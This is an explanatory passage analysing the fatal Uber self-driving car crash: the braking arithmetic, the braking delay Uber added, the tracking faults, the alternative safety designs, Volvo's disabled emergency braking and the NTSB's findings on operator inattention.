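The car was about 110 m away when it first detected her. At 44 mph (19.7 m/s), braking at 7 m/s², it needed 19.7²/(2 × 7) = 28 m to stop, so it had to brake at least 1.4 s before reaching her. The software recognized the danger 1.2 s before impact. It then waited another second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms from causing hard braking. Full braking without that delay would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 mph, but the car hit her at 39 mph.

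A Bayes filter that kept one track of her position and velocity, and treated the label as a separate uncertain variable, would have addressed the fault directly, because a change from "vehicle" to "bicycle" would have altered the prediction without erasing the record of her sideways motion. Worst-case reachability could also have helped if it had assumed that any nearby object could move in any direction at walking speed, but the car would have had to slow down for many objects that never entered its path.

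More accurate sensors would have helped little, because the software was discarding good data. A safety filter that received the same predicted paths would have approved the same actions. An independent filter could have worked. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it during automated driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

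The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It also criticized Uber's safety procedures and weak supervision of operators. Uber had relied on the operator as the backup for a system that alerted her only 0.2 s before impact.
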